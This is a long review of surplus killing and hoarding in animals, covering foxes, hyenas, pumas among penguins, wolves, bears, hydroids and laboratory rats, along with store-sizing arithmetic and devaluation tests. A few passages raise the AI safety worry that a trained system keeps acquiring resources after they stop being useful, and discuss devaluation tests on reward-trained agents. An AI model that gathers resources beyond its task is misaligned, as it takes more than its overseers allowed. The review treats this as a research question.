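# When animals and AI systems acquire more than they need: surplus killing, hoarding and learned drives in new environments

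## What it means to acquire more than one needs

Animals and people sometimes take, kill or store more than they use. Biologists call it surplus killing when a predator kills more prey than it eats at the time and stores or abandons the rest. In biology, hoarding means carrying items, usually food, to a place and keeping them there. Psychiatrists diagnose hoarding disorder in people who have persistent difficulty discarding possessions and whose clutter causes distress or impairment. AI safety researchers have a related worry that a system trained to gather something useful will keep gathering it after it stops being useful.

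A red fox that gets into a henhouse may kill most of the birds and leave with one. *Torpor patterns in common hamsters with and without access to food stores* describes hamsters that each received 2,000 grams of pellets to hoard, nearly ten times their own weight. When the experiment ended in April, none of them had eaten all of it. A person with hoarding disorder may keep so many old newspapers in the kitchen that nobody can cook there. All three acquire more than they use. It is harder to tell whether they acquire more than they need, because "need" can mean tonight's meal or a reserve for February.

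### Needs, drives and what ends them

Current need is what the animal or system can use now for the purpose that acquiring it serves. Expected need is what it is likely to use later, including a reserve against bad luck. Expected need depends on the animal's prospects, not on what it foresees, so a hamster's expected need includes food for winter even if the hamster does not anticipate winter.

A drive is a lasting tendency to pursue one kind of thing or act, set off by its own cues and internal states. The drive to gather food is different from the drive to eat it. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* separates appetitive behaviour (seeking and storing food) from consummatory behaviour (eating it). Different conditions start the two, and different hormones and neural tissue control them. For example, *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive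 and Ingestive Behavior* reports that Syrian hamsters hoard more after a period without food but don't eat more, and get by on lower energy expenditure and body fat. Measuring only what the hamsters ate would therefore miss the fast's effect on their motivation.

Animals can take much more food than they eat, which can distort measurements of how much they eat. In *Time-restricted feeding extends healthspan in both sexes*, a study of ageing in laboratory mice, the experimenters had to weigh the food that the mice had hoarded in their cages and subtract it from the amount taken from the feeder.

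A stopping signal is whatever ends acquisition. Some stopping signals are internal, such as satiety or the animal's response to a full store. Others are external, such as the food running out, the next item taking too much effort to get, or the remaining prey escaping. In an ordinary season, either kind is enough to end acquisition, and the resulting behaviour looks the same. But if scarcity has always ended the gathering, the animal may have no internal signal to end it when its surroundings change and food becomes plentiful.

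O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025), in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, suggest that small woodland birds work in roughly this way. Coal tits and their relatives hoard heavily in autumn and much less in winter. They propose that the birds hoard less because food becomes scarce and a hungry bird eats whatever it finds, leaving little to hide, and that the drive to hoard stays high all winter rather than fading once the store is full. If so, unlimited food in late winter should start the hoarding again. They have not tested this prediction in a controlled way, but they note that birds at winter feeders behave as predicted.

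### Acquisition for later

Caching is storing food for future use. Allen, Torres‐Romero and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Prey Hoisting Frequency by Leopards (Panthera pardus) is Associated With Kleptoparasitism* as a way of turning a short-lived surplus into a benefit during later scarcity. Arctic foxes collect more eggs than they can eat during the birds' short breeding season and keep the excess for the winter. Some species, such as hamsters, bring everything to one larder that they can defend. Others, including many birds that could not defend a larder, hide single items in many places so that a thief who finds one does not find them all.

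The risk of theft also affects how much effort an animal should put into protecting its surplus. Leopards haul carcasses into trees, which takes time and energy. Allen and colleagues compared six studies and found that leopards hoisted between 2.6% and 51.0% of their kills, with the highest rates where they live alongside both lions and spotted hyenas, which steal carcasses. The comparison can't settle the cause, because the studies used different methods and the sites also differed in the availability of trees and the presence of people. The pattern is still what one would expect if leopards protect leftovers because they will want them later.

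Animals can even store food they do not currently want to eat. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, review earlier experiments that let jays eat one food until they had little desire for it. The jays still preferred to store that food when it was going to be missing later. Some researchers infer that jays plan ahead. Sceptics reply that the birds may repeat storing choices that were rewarded when they recovered food earlier, or that they tend to store more of a food where they have encountered less of it. Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which planning and this second tendency predicted opposite patterns, and ran two versions of it with a colony of nine jays. The birds spread their caches evenly over the compartments, which fitted neither hypothesis. A store can therefore serve a future need even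 when it is unclear what, if anything, the animal knows about that need.

### How large a sensible store is

Suppose an animal has one autumn to fill a food store. Its need over the winter is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100 units. Each unit it lacks does 9 points of harm, in lost weight or risk of death, and each unit left over in spring does 1 point, mostly through the effort of carrying it. A store of 50 units, the average need, would be too small, because a missing unit does nine times as much harm as a leftover one.

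Take a store that already holds *q* units and consider adding one more. With probability (100 − *q*)/100 the winter's need exceeds *q*, and the extra unit saves a cost of 9. With probability *q*/100 the need falls short of *q*, and the extra unit adds a cost of 1. Adding is worthwhile as long as

9 × (100 − *q*)/100 > 1 × *q*/100,

which holds for every *q* below 90. The best store is therefore 90 units, the 90th percentile of need.

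In nine winters out of ten the animal needs less than 90 units. Its need in those winters averages 45, so an average of 45 units remain. In the tenth winter nothing remains. The average leftover across all winters is therefore 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 units, or 45% of what the animal gathered. The total penalty for storing 90 units averages 45 (40.5 for the leftovers and 4.5 for the rare shortages), compared with 125 for storing 50 units. A visitor who opened the store each spring would nearly always find unused food and might well mistake this policy for a problem with the animal.

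The general rule is to store up to the percentile of need given by

shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost).

Here that is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to stock. The economist Francis Edgeworth seems to have solved it first, in 1888, when he worked out how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals. If a missing unit is only as harmful as a spare one, the best store in the example falls to 50 units. If it is 99 times as harmful, the best store rises to 99, with about 49 left over on average. For a small animal in a hard winter, where a shortage can mean starvation, a high ratio seems more realistic than a low one.

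Under this rule, the animal should never have more than 100 units available, however much worse a shortage is than a surplus, because need never exceeds 100. Losses raise the amount it must gather (an animal that loses a third of its caches to thieves has to put away 135 units to keep 90), but they don't raise the amount it should have available after those losses. If a keeper guarantees food every day, the range of need shrinks towards zero and the best store shrinks with it, however little effort it takes to carry pellets across a cage. The example covers one season and assumes that every missing unit does the same harm, which is surely untrue of real hunger. If large shortages did disproportionately more harm, the best store would be larger.

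### Four explanations of an excess

A surplus alone is weak evidence that a drive no longer depends on need. The apparent excess may be a store for later use, a by-product of another drive, the result of a mismatch with a new environment, or a sign of a disorder in the individual. These explanations lead to different predictions about what will happen if someone changes the conditions.

If the excess is a provision against shortage, it should grow when shortage becomes more likely or more dangerous and shrink when storing becomes harder or riskier, and the animal should draw on it when supplies fail. Syrian hamsters fit this pattern because they hoard more after a fast, and so do leopards, which hoist more of their kills into trees when other carnivores are likely to steal them.

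A surplus is a by-product when it results from a drive that doesn't aim at a surplus. For example, the movement of panicking hens may trigger a fox's attack whether or not the fox is hungry. The fox would then kill hens it has no use for. It would be evidence for this if the fox stopped killing when the hens stopped fluttering, even with plenty still within reach, and took little interest in the bodies.

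The coal tits show how hard it can be to tell a by-product from provision. O'Hagan and colleagues offered seven birds small pieces of peanut, some soaked in water and some in bitter quinine. The birds finished 71% of the plain pieces they took and 22% of the bitter ones. They hoarded unfinished pieces of both kinds at the same rate, although they could have dropped the bitter ones and fetched better nuts. In a follow-up with larger pieces, they hoarded the plain ones somewhat more often, so taste had some effect. O'Hagan and colleagues call the decision to hoard compulsive and automatic, meaning that a bird tends to hide a nut once it has stopped eating it. They add that the habit may still be useful, since bitter food is better than none when food is scarce. Three birds later learned to recognise bitter pieces by colour and stopped picking them up. Expecting a bitter taste therefore determined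 which nuts they took, even though discovering it afterwards had done little to stop them hoarding.

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that increased fitness in past environments does worse in a new one because the environment changed. It can be recognised when ordinary, healthy individuals acquire too much in the new environment and stop when the old limits return. There must also be evidence that the trait increased fitness under the old conditions. In *Surplus killing by introduced predators in Australia*, Short, Kinnear and Robley (2002) collected cases of surplus killing of native mammals and birds by introduced foxes. They suggested that the native prey may have lacked effective defences against such predators. Elsewhere, the escape of the remaining prey is an external signal that stops the killing. If the native prey lacked effective defences, that signal was missing.

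Calling the behaviour a disorder places the fault in the individual. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, use the philosopher Jerome Wakefield's definition of a disorder as a dysfunction that harms the person who has it. The evidence favours disorder when an individual keeps acquiring where others in the same conditions stop, suffers for it, and doesn't recover when the surroundings return to normal. This is harder to judge in old or sick animals. The ageing mice in *Time-restricted feeding extends healthspan in both sexes* hoarded more late in life and when ill. Their stopping signal may have been failing, or hoarding more may have been an appropriate response, because shortage is more dangerous to a frail animal.

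More than one of these explanations can be true of the same case, because mismatch concerns a trait's history and "by-product" describes the mechanism operating at the time. A fox could kill surplus hens both because attacking has its own trigger and because henhouses are a recent invention.

### The devaluation test

The by-product explanation implies that acquiring can continue regardless of what the acquired thing is worth. Psychologists can check this directly with a devaluation test, in which they make the thing useless or unwanted and see whether the pursuit declines. The classic version comes from two Cambridge experiments on rats.

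In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. The rats also received another kind of food whether or not they pressed, on separate days in the first experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to pair the food with an injection that makes the animal ill. A gentler alternative is to let the animal eat its fill of the food just before the test. In the final test, the rats could press the lever again but received no food.

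The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls.

The design rules out some other explanations of that result. Both groups had acquired an aversion to a food, so aversion training itself can't explain the difference, and later checks confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now repellent. Psychologists call an action goal-directed when it depends on the current value of its outcome.

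When pressing has become a habit, by contrast, the situation itself triggers it, and the rat keeps pressing for a pellet that it would refuse if offered one. Habits tend to form with long training, but the amount of training is not the only factor. Bouton reports that rats which can press freely over long sessions may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. In one of his laboratory's experiments, a 30-second tone signalled the periods when pressing could earn a pellet, and pressing was still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. A habit did form when the experimenters arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, but not when only half the tones did. Bouton suspects that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable. Habits also weaken in a different chamber, so the result of a devaluation test applies only to a particular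 response, training history and place.

Persistence after devaluation can have causes other than habit. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment by Claire Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes they had learned were now worthless. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Someone who doesn't know what a lever does will also keep pressing it, even without an unusually strong habit.

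A devaluation test of storing has to remove the animal's expected need for the food as well as its current need. A hamster that keeps hoarding on a full stomach has not failed the test, since it may want the food next month. The same is true of the jays that stored a food they were tired of, and of the coal tits with their bitter but edible nuts. A proper test would make the stored food worthless for later as well, let the animal learn this when it is not storing, and then check whether it keeps storing.

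The procedure requires a subject that learns to act for an outcome, a way to change the outcome's value separately from the action, and a period of observation without feedback. The subject doesn't need to eat or be able to report what it wants, so artificial agents trained by reward can meet these requirements. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the usual comparison, in which model-based agents resemble goal-directed action and model-free agents resemble habit. A model-based agent works out where an action leads and what that result is worth now, so its behaviour can change as soon as the result loses its value. A model-free agent stores a score for the action based on past rewards, and the score stays high until new experience corrects it. The match with habit is loose. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent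 accounts tie habits to repetition alone.

Machines have a large advantage as subjects because experimenters can copy them exactly. Schulz and Scheuber propose training one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then set the reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless, and test both copies without feedback. They report no results from this design. They also warn that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about the mechanism, and they would add interventions on the agent's internal workings.

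A machine may also fail the test through incompetence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may come from limited ability rather than the absence of a goal, and it runs standard capability tests on its agent first. In a devaluation test, the sensible precaution is to offer the machine the worthless outcome and a useful one side by side. If it can't tell them apart, the fact that it keeps pressing the lever shows very little about what drives it.

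## Surplus killing by predators

A devaluation test would be hard to run on a wild fox, so most of the evidence on surplus killing comes from counting carcasses. From a count, researchers can tell how many animals died and how much of them the predator ate, but not whether the predator was hungry, whether it would have come back for the rest, or what ended the killing.

### Kruuk's foxes and hyenas

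The Dutch biologist Hans Kruuk coined the term "surplus killing" after studying red foxes in England and spotted hyenas in Africa. The foxes raided a colony of black-headed gulls at Ravenglass in Cumberland. According to a review of his monograph, *Predators and Anti-predator Behaviour of the Black-headed Gull*, the local foxes killed 825 adult gulls in 1962, 230 of them in one night, as well as 1,100 young. Kruuk inferred much of what the predators did from their tracks in the sand. In one attack, up to 19 hyenas killed 82 Thomson's gazelles and badly injured another 27, but ate just 16% of what they killed.

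In *Surplus killing by carnivores* (1972), Kruuk explained such events by dividing predation into searching, hunting, catching, killing and eating. He proposed that a full stomach curbs searching and hunting more than it curbs catching and killing. A sated fox would seldom go looking for gulls, but if it was already among gulls that didn't get away, it would keep killing them. Satiety would still limit the killing on most nights, because a predator that isn't searching rarely comes within reach of prey.

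The proposal matters only if carnivores are often full. Jeschke (2007), in *When carnivores are “full and lazy”*, compared the energy needs of 16 bird and mammal species with their kill rates. He estimated that they reach satiation 88% of the time on average. If carnivores are full that often and surplus killing is less common, something usually keeps full carnivores from killing. They may stop searching, as Kruuk thought. Most prey may also be hard to catch, which would limit full and hungry predators equally.

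Experiments on insects support Kruuk's proposal about searching better than his proposal about killing. *Internal state effects on behavioral shifts in freely behaving praying mantises* describes earlier work in which starved mantises chased their prey and gradually switched to ambush as they became full. Injecting insulin produced the same change. A mantis waiting in ambush can still catch prey that walks past, which is consistent with Kruuk's proposal. But the mantises also struck at prey less often after eating, so satiety weakened the last steps of the sequence too.

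Killer flies stop attacking altogether when they are full. *The Killer Fly Hunger Games* describes experiments in which hungry flies attacked moving beads used as artificial prey, while satiated flies ignored them. Killer flies eat one another, so a fly that attacks may itself be killed, and a full fly has little to gain from that risk. A gull poses much less danger to a fox. Perhaps an internal signal that stops the attack evolves mainly where needless attacks are dangerous for the predator, but two insects and a fox are too few cases to establish this.

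### Whether killing has a motivation of its own

Kruuk's proposal doesn't explain why a full predator kills at all. The German ethologist Paul Leyhausen thought that cats have separate motivations for stalking, catching, killing and eating. When he gave cats one mouse after another, the cats stopped eating first. They went on killing for a while, then caught mice without killing them, and kept stalking longest. If hunger alone drove the whole sequence, the steps would probably stop at about the same time.

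However, Kruuk expected a full stomach to curb the early steps of hunting most, whereas Leyhausen's cats lost the late steps first. The setting may explain some of the difference. A cat shut in a room with mice has already found them and can stalk them with little effort, while a sated fox would have to leave its den and travel to the gulls.

In a 1976 experiment, Robert Adamec presented cats with a live rat while they were eating a food they liked. The cats left the food, killed the rat and then went back to the food. A lack of better food therefore can't explain the killing. The behaviour could still serve a cat's need for food, because a cat that finished its meal first would often lose the rat. The experiment is good evidence that killing can take priority over eating, but it doesn't show whether a cat would kill when it had no use for more food, now or later.

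Experience also affects how readily a predator kills. The review *Killing behaviors in rodents* describes experiments in which pairs of food-deprived rats competed for a food source that only one of them could reach at a time. Rats with this history killed four times more mice than rats that had only gone without food. In another experiment, rats that had lived on dead mice killed live ones more often than rats that had lived on chow, both when hungry and when they could eat as much as they liked. A diet of raw beef made no difference, so the effect probably came from familiarity with mice as food rather than a taste for meat.

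These results show that killing doesn't depend only on hunger at the moment of the attack, but it may still depend on food. A rat that has learned that mice are edible, or that rivals will take its food, has a reason to kill based on what it expects to need.

### Pumas among penguins

One of the largest recent cases comes from Islote Lobos National Park, on the Atlantic coast of Argentina, where Magellanic penguins breed on three islets. At low tide, bars of sand and sediment connect the islets to the mainland, generally for three or four hours twice a day, and a puma can walk across. *Surplus Killing of Magellanic Penguins (Spheniscus magellanicus) by Puma (Puma concolor)* (Hombre, Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes the killings there during the 2025–2026 breeding season.

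On 18 October 2025, visitors to the islet of La Pastosa reported no dead penguins. Two days later, researchers found about 185 adults dead among the nests and fresh puma tracks leading towards the colony. The next day they found around 190 more on a second islet, where the carcasses were more decomposed. Park rangers recorded another 420 dead on La Pastosa between 22 and 28 January, and at least 166 on the second islet in early February. In total, at least 961 penguins died, 887 of them adults and 74 chicks. The carcasses had bites to the neck, and some were missing their heads, but the predator had eaten little or nothing of them.

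The 887 adults made up 3.52% of the park's approximately 25,224 breeding adults. Hombre and colleagues treat this figure as a minimum. It also leaves out any chicks that died because they had lost their parents.

The researchers don't know what caused the killings, and they have no data on whether there were more pumas than usual or less prey on land. The tide had also connected the islets to the mainland in earlier years, and the penguins had nested just as densely, yet the only similar deaths in the four previous seasons were four adults in October 2024. Access to crowded prey was therefore not enough to cause surplus killing. A particular puma may have discovered the colonies and kept returning, but nobody has tested this.

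Hombre and colleagues cite Kruuk's suggestion that predators may go on catching and killing after satiation when vulnerable prey is still available. The penguin deaths may not be an example of this. The only puma anyone saw was a badly emaciated adult with an exposed fracture in its left hind leg. Rangers found it resting among the nests in January and saw it leaving the second islet in February. Nobody saw a puma during the October killings, and more than one may have been involved over the season.

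The proportion of penguins eaten is also weak evidence of how hungry the puma was, either when it arrived or when it killed the last bird. Even a starving puma can eat only a few penguins at a time. If it killed 150 in a visit and ate its fill, nearly all the carcasses would still be intact, and a survey would report little consumption. The puma could therefore have become full that night, even if it was emaciated.

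Rangers counted 303 dead penguins on La Pastosa on 22 January, another 78 on the 24th and 39 more on the 28th, marking carcasses to avoid counting any twice. If the later birds died between the surveys, a puma kept killing within reach of hundreds of carcasses it had barely eaten. It is hard to explain this as storing food, unless the older meat had already spoiled in the summer heat.

Pumas also kill penguins at Monte León National Park, more than 1,000 km to the south, where the colony is on the mainland and pumas can reach it without waiting for the tide. Serota and colleagues and Lera and colleagues documented repeated visits there, including several episodes that look like surplus killing. The pumas also eat penguins, which Serota and colleagues describe as a marine subsidy. Lera and colleagues found that puma predation alone would not necessarily wipe out the colony when conditions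 are good, but that it could contribute to a decline if few chicks or juveniles survive. Monte León has about 44,000 breeding pairs, so losing 887 adults would remove roughly 1% of its breeders, less than a third of the proportion lost at Islote Lobos.

### Kills that turned out to be useful

Some killing that looks wasteful turns out not to be when observers watch for longer. *Fishing behavior in the red fox* (Tobajas and Díaz‐Ruiz, 2022) describes a male fox that two biologists watched in southern Spain on a March afternoon in 2016. In 12 attempts, the fox caught 10 carp of about a kilogram each that had come into the shallows to spawn. It carried them 20 or 30 metres from the water and left, hid or buried them there, without eating a substantial part of any. After 52 minutes, a female came out of the scrub and took one of the largest fish, and the male didn't interfere.

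A male fox that killed ten carp and ate very little would meet most definitions of surplus killing. Tobajas and Díaz‐Ruiz think it more likely that he was storing food for a mate and pups. It was the right season for pups, although the researchers didn't see any. The fox needed little food at the time, but he may have expected to feed a family, and the carp would be easy to catch for only a short time.

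Wolves sometimes return to kills they left unfinished. The International Wolf Center's *What is surplus killing, and why do wolves do it?* draws on the work of the centre's founder, the wolf biologist L. David Mech. In Denali National Park, Alaska, six wolves killed at least 17 caribou around 7 February 1991. Five days later, between 30% and 95% of each carcass had been eaten or stored. By mid-April the wolves had dug up several of the carcasses and fed on them again. Mech expects that wolves would generally return to such kills when hunting became harder, if scavengers hadn't finished them. The Denali case is well observed and supports him, but a single case can't establish how often wolves return.

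Brown bears often eat only the fattiest parts of a salmon, and sometimes they kill one and eat none of it. Whether this is wasteful depends on what else the bear could do with its time.

Suppose a bear is holding a poor salmon that takes 10 minutes to eat and yields 6 units of energy, or 0.6 units a minute. A good salmon also takes 10 minutes to eat but yields 12 units. If the bear drops the poor fish and catches a good one in 2 minutes, it gets 12 units in 12 minutes, or 1 unit a minute. If the next catch would take 20 minutes, it gets 12 units in 30 minutes, or 0.4 units a minute, so it should eat the poor fish instead. The two choices are equal when the next catch takes 10 minutes. A bear that chooses the option with more energy per minute should discard more fish when salmon are plentiful and when the fish it is holding is poor.

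Lincoln and Quinn (2019), in *Optimal foraging or surplus killing*, compared this explanation with the possibility that bears discard fish at random or simply because there are many of them. Both explanations allow for more discarding when salmon are abundant, but they differ on whether the quality of the fish matters. In 21 consecutive years of surveys of sockeye salmon carcasses in Alaska, bears discarded more fish when salmon were abundant, late in the run, and when the fish were of low quality. They were also less likely to eat the belly, body and brain of fish in poor condition. Lincoln and Quinn found no clear evidence of surplus killing.

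They use that term more narrowly than most, for killing that brings the predator no benefit. In the broad sense of killing more than it eats, a bear that drops a dead salmon is still a surplus killer. Their result explains why the bear doesn't eat the fish, but it is less helpful in explaining why the bear kills a fish it will then reject. Where salmon are packed into a shallow stream, though, an unnecessary bite must take little effort. The surveys also didn't measure the bears or their other sources of food, both of which probably affect what the bears discard.

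### How people distort the record

People often interrupt the episodes they later describe as wasteful. The Spanish fox left when it noticed the biologists. If it hadn't already begun to hide its fish, they would have recorded ten abandoned carp. A farmer who hears a commotion in the henhouse drives the fox away and clears up the dead birds, so the fox can't come back for them. Wildlife Online's *Does surplus killing represent a waste of energy for foxes?* argues that the killing wastes energy only if something prevents the fox from recovering its prey.

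The same problem affects two well-known wolf cases described by the International Wolf Center. In March 2016, a pack in Wyoming killed 19 elk, and the press reported a slaughter. State officials disposed of the carcasses, so nobody can know whether the wolves would have returned. In Idaho, nine wolves killed 70 sheep in one night, and federal agents then killed the wolves.

Researchers can also limit how much a predator eats by removing its kills. *Corkscrew Seals* describes a male grey seal that killed pups and ate little of each. The seal didn't feed again on a carcass after its first meal, which the researchers took as a sign that it wasn't storing food. But they often retrieved the carcasses within a few hours of death, so the seal had little time to return to them.

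Published cases also probably overstate the size of a typical event and understate how often small ones happen. Lucherini, Guerisoli and Luengos Vidal (2018), in *Surplus killing by pumas Puma concolor*, found only nine mentions of surplus killing by pumas in 73 publications, but between 25% and 33% of ranchers in central Argentina reported it. The median event involved 23 animals in the literature and 7 in the records the team collected. Second-hand stories gave higher figures than first-hand reports and verified events. Lucherini and colleagues found little evidence that female pumas were teaching their kittens to hunt, as many of the ranchers believed.

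Observers can also underestimate surplus killing. If scavengers strip a carcass before anyone examines it, a kill that the predator abandoned can look like one that it ate. A wolf that returns to an old kill may also be eating leftovers from a surplus it didn't plan, rather than caribou it killed in order to store.

### When prey don't get away

Even with these corrections, predators sometimes kill far more than they could use, mostly when the prey can't escape or don't try. According to Mech, wolves rarely kill wild prey in surplus. He saw it only twice in 30 years of studying wolves and deer, and researchers studying wolves and moose saw it in only three of 40 winters. All the reported cases with wild prey happened during a few weeks of late winter or spring when the snow was unusually deep.

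Mech argues that the wolves are responding normally to an abnormal situation. Prey are usually so hard to catch that a wolf benefits from killing whenever it can. In deep snow, where prey are easier to catch, the same response leads wolves to kill more than they need. On this view, a wolf rarely needs an internal signal to stop killing.

Livestock create the same situation more often. In December 1973, two wolves in Sweden killed eight reindeer in one night of heavy snowfall, and 40 over two weeks. Judging by the tracks, most of the reindeer had not tried to flee. Lucherini and colleagues suggest that a large number of easy victims disrupts a puma's normal hunting sequence, and that confinement, stormy weather and poor defences probably contribute. A henhouse combines confinement with poor defences. When a predator kills one hen, the others can't flee as they might in an open field.

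The comparison with Australia helps to separate the effect of prey's weak defences from the effects of bad weather and confinement. European settlers introduced foxes to Australia, where the native animals had never encountered them. Short and colleagues set aside attacks on captive and closely confined animals and compared the remaining cases with surplus killing on continents where predator and prey had evolved together. On those continents, surplus killing tended to be uncommon and to coincide with synchronised births, extreme weather or seasonal food storage. The Australian cases didn't follow that pattern. They included old anecdotes from the period when foxes were spreading across the mainland and recent incidents on islands that foxes had only just reached. Because of this contrast, Short and colleagues attribute the Australian killings to the prey's weak defences.

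This fits the idea that a missing external signal causes the excess, but their survey found no examples of surplus killing by feral cats. Cats are also introduced predators in Australia, and the native animals had no evolutionary experience of them either. If naive prey were enough to cause surplus killing, cats should have done it too, as foxes did. Perhaps cats hunt in a way that brings them to one victim at a time, or perhaps nobody notices small dead animals scattered in the bush. Either way, the predator's habits matter as well as the prey's defences. When Leyhausen supplied his cats with mice one after another, they killed mice they didn't eat.

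Dingoes reached Australia 3,500 to 4,000 years before foxes, and most of the surplus killing attributed to dingoes involves calves and sheep. To explain this, Short and colleagues point to differences in hunting style and prey size, and to how sparse dingoes were before Europeans arrived, rather than to native animals having had time to adapt.

Surplus killing by foxes may have contributed greatly to the extinction or retreat of many native Australian species. Counting dead animals can't establish this, because some would have died soon anyway. *Predation by introduced foxes on native bush rats in Australia* reports an experiment that reduced fox numbers at some sites for 22 months, while foxes at the other sites remained typically five times as dense. The number of bush rats didn't change in response. The foxes may mostly have been killing rats that would have died of something else. Bush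 rats still live alongside foxes, so they may not be representative of the species that disappeared. The result shows that foxes can kill native prey without reducing its numbers, at least where predation is light.

### Killing without a brain

*Cordylophora caspia* is a hydroid, a small colonial relative of jellyfish that lives attached to a surface and has no brain. Nandini, Sarma and Dumont (2026), in *Effect of salinity on the feeding behavior of Cordylophora caspia*, call it a surplus killer. They put one hydroid in 10 millilitres of water with between 5 and 60 copepods (tiny crustaceans) and counted the survivors after two hours. More than 80% of the copepods died, regardless of how many there were at the start. In the containers that started with 60, at least 48 died, although the hydroid handled only two or three animals at once. It killed less than 40% of rotifers, which are smaller.

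Nandini and colleagues write that the hydroid killed nearby prey "either accidentally or on purpose". They assume it would have eaten them eventually, but they didn't observe it for long enough to check. They counted every animal no longer alive as a kill and don't describe any containers holding only prey, so some of the copepods may have died of other causes. In some cases the hydroid had sucked out the soft parts and discarded the shell, which makes an eaten copepod easy to mistake for a wasted one.

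Even if the hydroids killed all the dead copepods, the surplus could have a simple cause. Hydroids catch prey with stinging cells on their tentacles. If those cells fire when a copepod touches them, and copepods bump into the tentacles faster than the hydroid can eat them, dead copepods will accumulate. This can happen without the hydroid seeking copepods or wanting them dead, just as a gill net left in a river overnight can kill more fish than its owner will eat.

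Surplus killing does not imply a drive to kill, because several mechanisms can produce it. Showing a drive requires evidence that the animal pursues killing. For the hydroid, a first test would be whether hunger changes how readily it stings. If a full hydroid stings as often as a starved one, fullness stops it from swallowing but not from stinging.

Larger animals can also kill without eating for reasons that have little to do with a drive to kill. The field mice in *Quantity judgments in the context of risk/reward decision making* hunted ants in a small arena until none remained. With 30 or more ants, they killed significantly more than they could eat. But the ants bit them, and the mice jumped and froze as if in distress, so some of the killing may have been self-defence. *Lethal interactions among forest‐grouse predators are numerous, motivated by hunger and carcasses* reports that 51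 of 54 weasels killed by other predators in Belarus were left uneaten. Weasels may taste bad, and a predator that pounces on a rustle in the grass can't tell a weasel from a vole until it has caught it. The same paper describes a cougar that killed but didn't eat a coyote beside a carcass, and killed and ate four others when no carcass was nearby. The first coyote was probably a rival for the meat.

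The cats are better evidence that predators can be motivated to kill by something other than wanting to eat, because they kept stalking and catching prey after they had stopped eating, with no rival to remove and no ants biting them. A stricter experiment would make the predator work for access to prey that it had learned it could neither eat nor store. If a fox still worked for the chance to kill, its drive to kill would no longer depend on its need for food. If it killed only when prey was already within reach, Kruuk's account would be enough to explain the killing.

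## Hoarding by laboratory rats and hamsters

Hoarding is easier to study than surplus killing. A rodent will hoard in a cage day after day, and the researcher can control how much it eats, what it can carry home and what happens to the store afterwards. Since 1939, psychologists have used this control to test whether animals hoard because they need food. Their results conflict, partly because the cage affects hoarding.

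### The alley and the bin

Bentley (1967), in *The Effects of Subcortical Brain Damage on Hoarding*, describes the usual method of testing hoarding in rats. A rat lives alone in a cage with a sliding door that opens onto an alley with a bin of food pellets at the far end. Once a day the experimenter opens the door, usually for about half an hour, and then counts the pellets the rat has carried back to its cage. In Bentley's version the alley was 4 feet long, and she first reduced each rat to 90% of its starting weight.

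The psychologist John Stamm studied rats this way at Caltech in the 1950s. According to his *Hoarding*, a rat seldom starts hoarding at once. It may spend days or weeks stretching out of the cage, exploring the nearest part of the alley and retreating. Then it abruptly begins to hoard, carrying many pellets on the first day. Within a few days it may bring home as many as 120 in half an hour. The number then falls slowly to a level that lasts for a long time. After each count, the experimenter puts the pellets back in the bin.

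The number of pellets a rat brings home depends on more than its motivation to store food. When experimenters moved practised rats into a strange cage, the rats brought home about a tenth as many pellets and often dropped others in the alley outside. Replacing the pellets in the bin with new ones cut the average number brought home to a third on the first day. A low score can therefore mean that the rat is wary. The early literature needs careful reading, because sources disagree even about the effect of a strange cage. Andrews-McClymont, Lilienfeld and Duke (2013), in *Evaluating an Animal Model of Compulsive Hoarding in Humans*, write that a strange cage increased hoarding in a 1944 experiment by Miller and Viek. Bentley writes that changing the cage in that experiment reduced hoarding, which agrees with Stamm.

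A hungry rat also carries pellets home to eat them. Stamm separated this behavior from hoarding by removing a strip of cortex along the midline of the brain, about 13% of the cortical surface, from 15 rats. Their hoarding scores fell by 73% on average. Removing the same amount from the sides of the cortex in eight other rats made no appreciable difference. The rats without the midline strip still ran to the bin and back in about seven seconds, took home a few pellets and ate them, but they no longer built up a pile. Hoarding therefore depends on brain tissue that isn't required for fetching a meal.

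### Whether rats hoard because they are hungry

Andrews-McClymont and colleagues found four different answers to the question of how food deprivation affects hoarding in rats. Stellar concluded in 1943 that rats hoard only if they have been deprived of food. Bindra argued in 1947 that deprivation was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that hoarding and eating had the same motivation. Smith and Ross reported in 1953 that deprivation inhibited hoarding. Cabanac and Swiergiel found in 1989 that starved rats hoarded more without eating more, which is hard to reconcile with Bindra's claim that the two behaviors share a motivation. Stellar's claim is too strong, because Porter, Webster and Licklider had shown by 1951 that rats will hoard without being deprived.

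Some of this disagreement may arise because "deprivation" can mean either a long shortage of food or hunger at the time of the test. Stamm's rats had been short of food for days, on a limited ration of about 15 grams, but they ate it just before the test and were not especially hungry when the door opened. Rats that had not eaten beforehand hoarded less because they spent part of the test eating the first pellets they brought home. A period of shortage can therefore increase hoarding, while hunger during the test interferes with it. Denenberg found in 1952 that rats tested in groups similarly ate more and hoarded less than when they were alone, perhaps because seeing other rats eat encouraged them to eat too.

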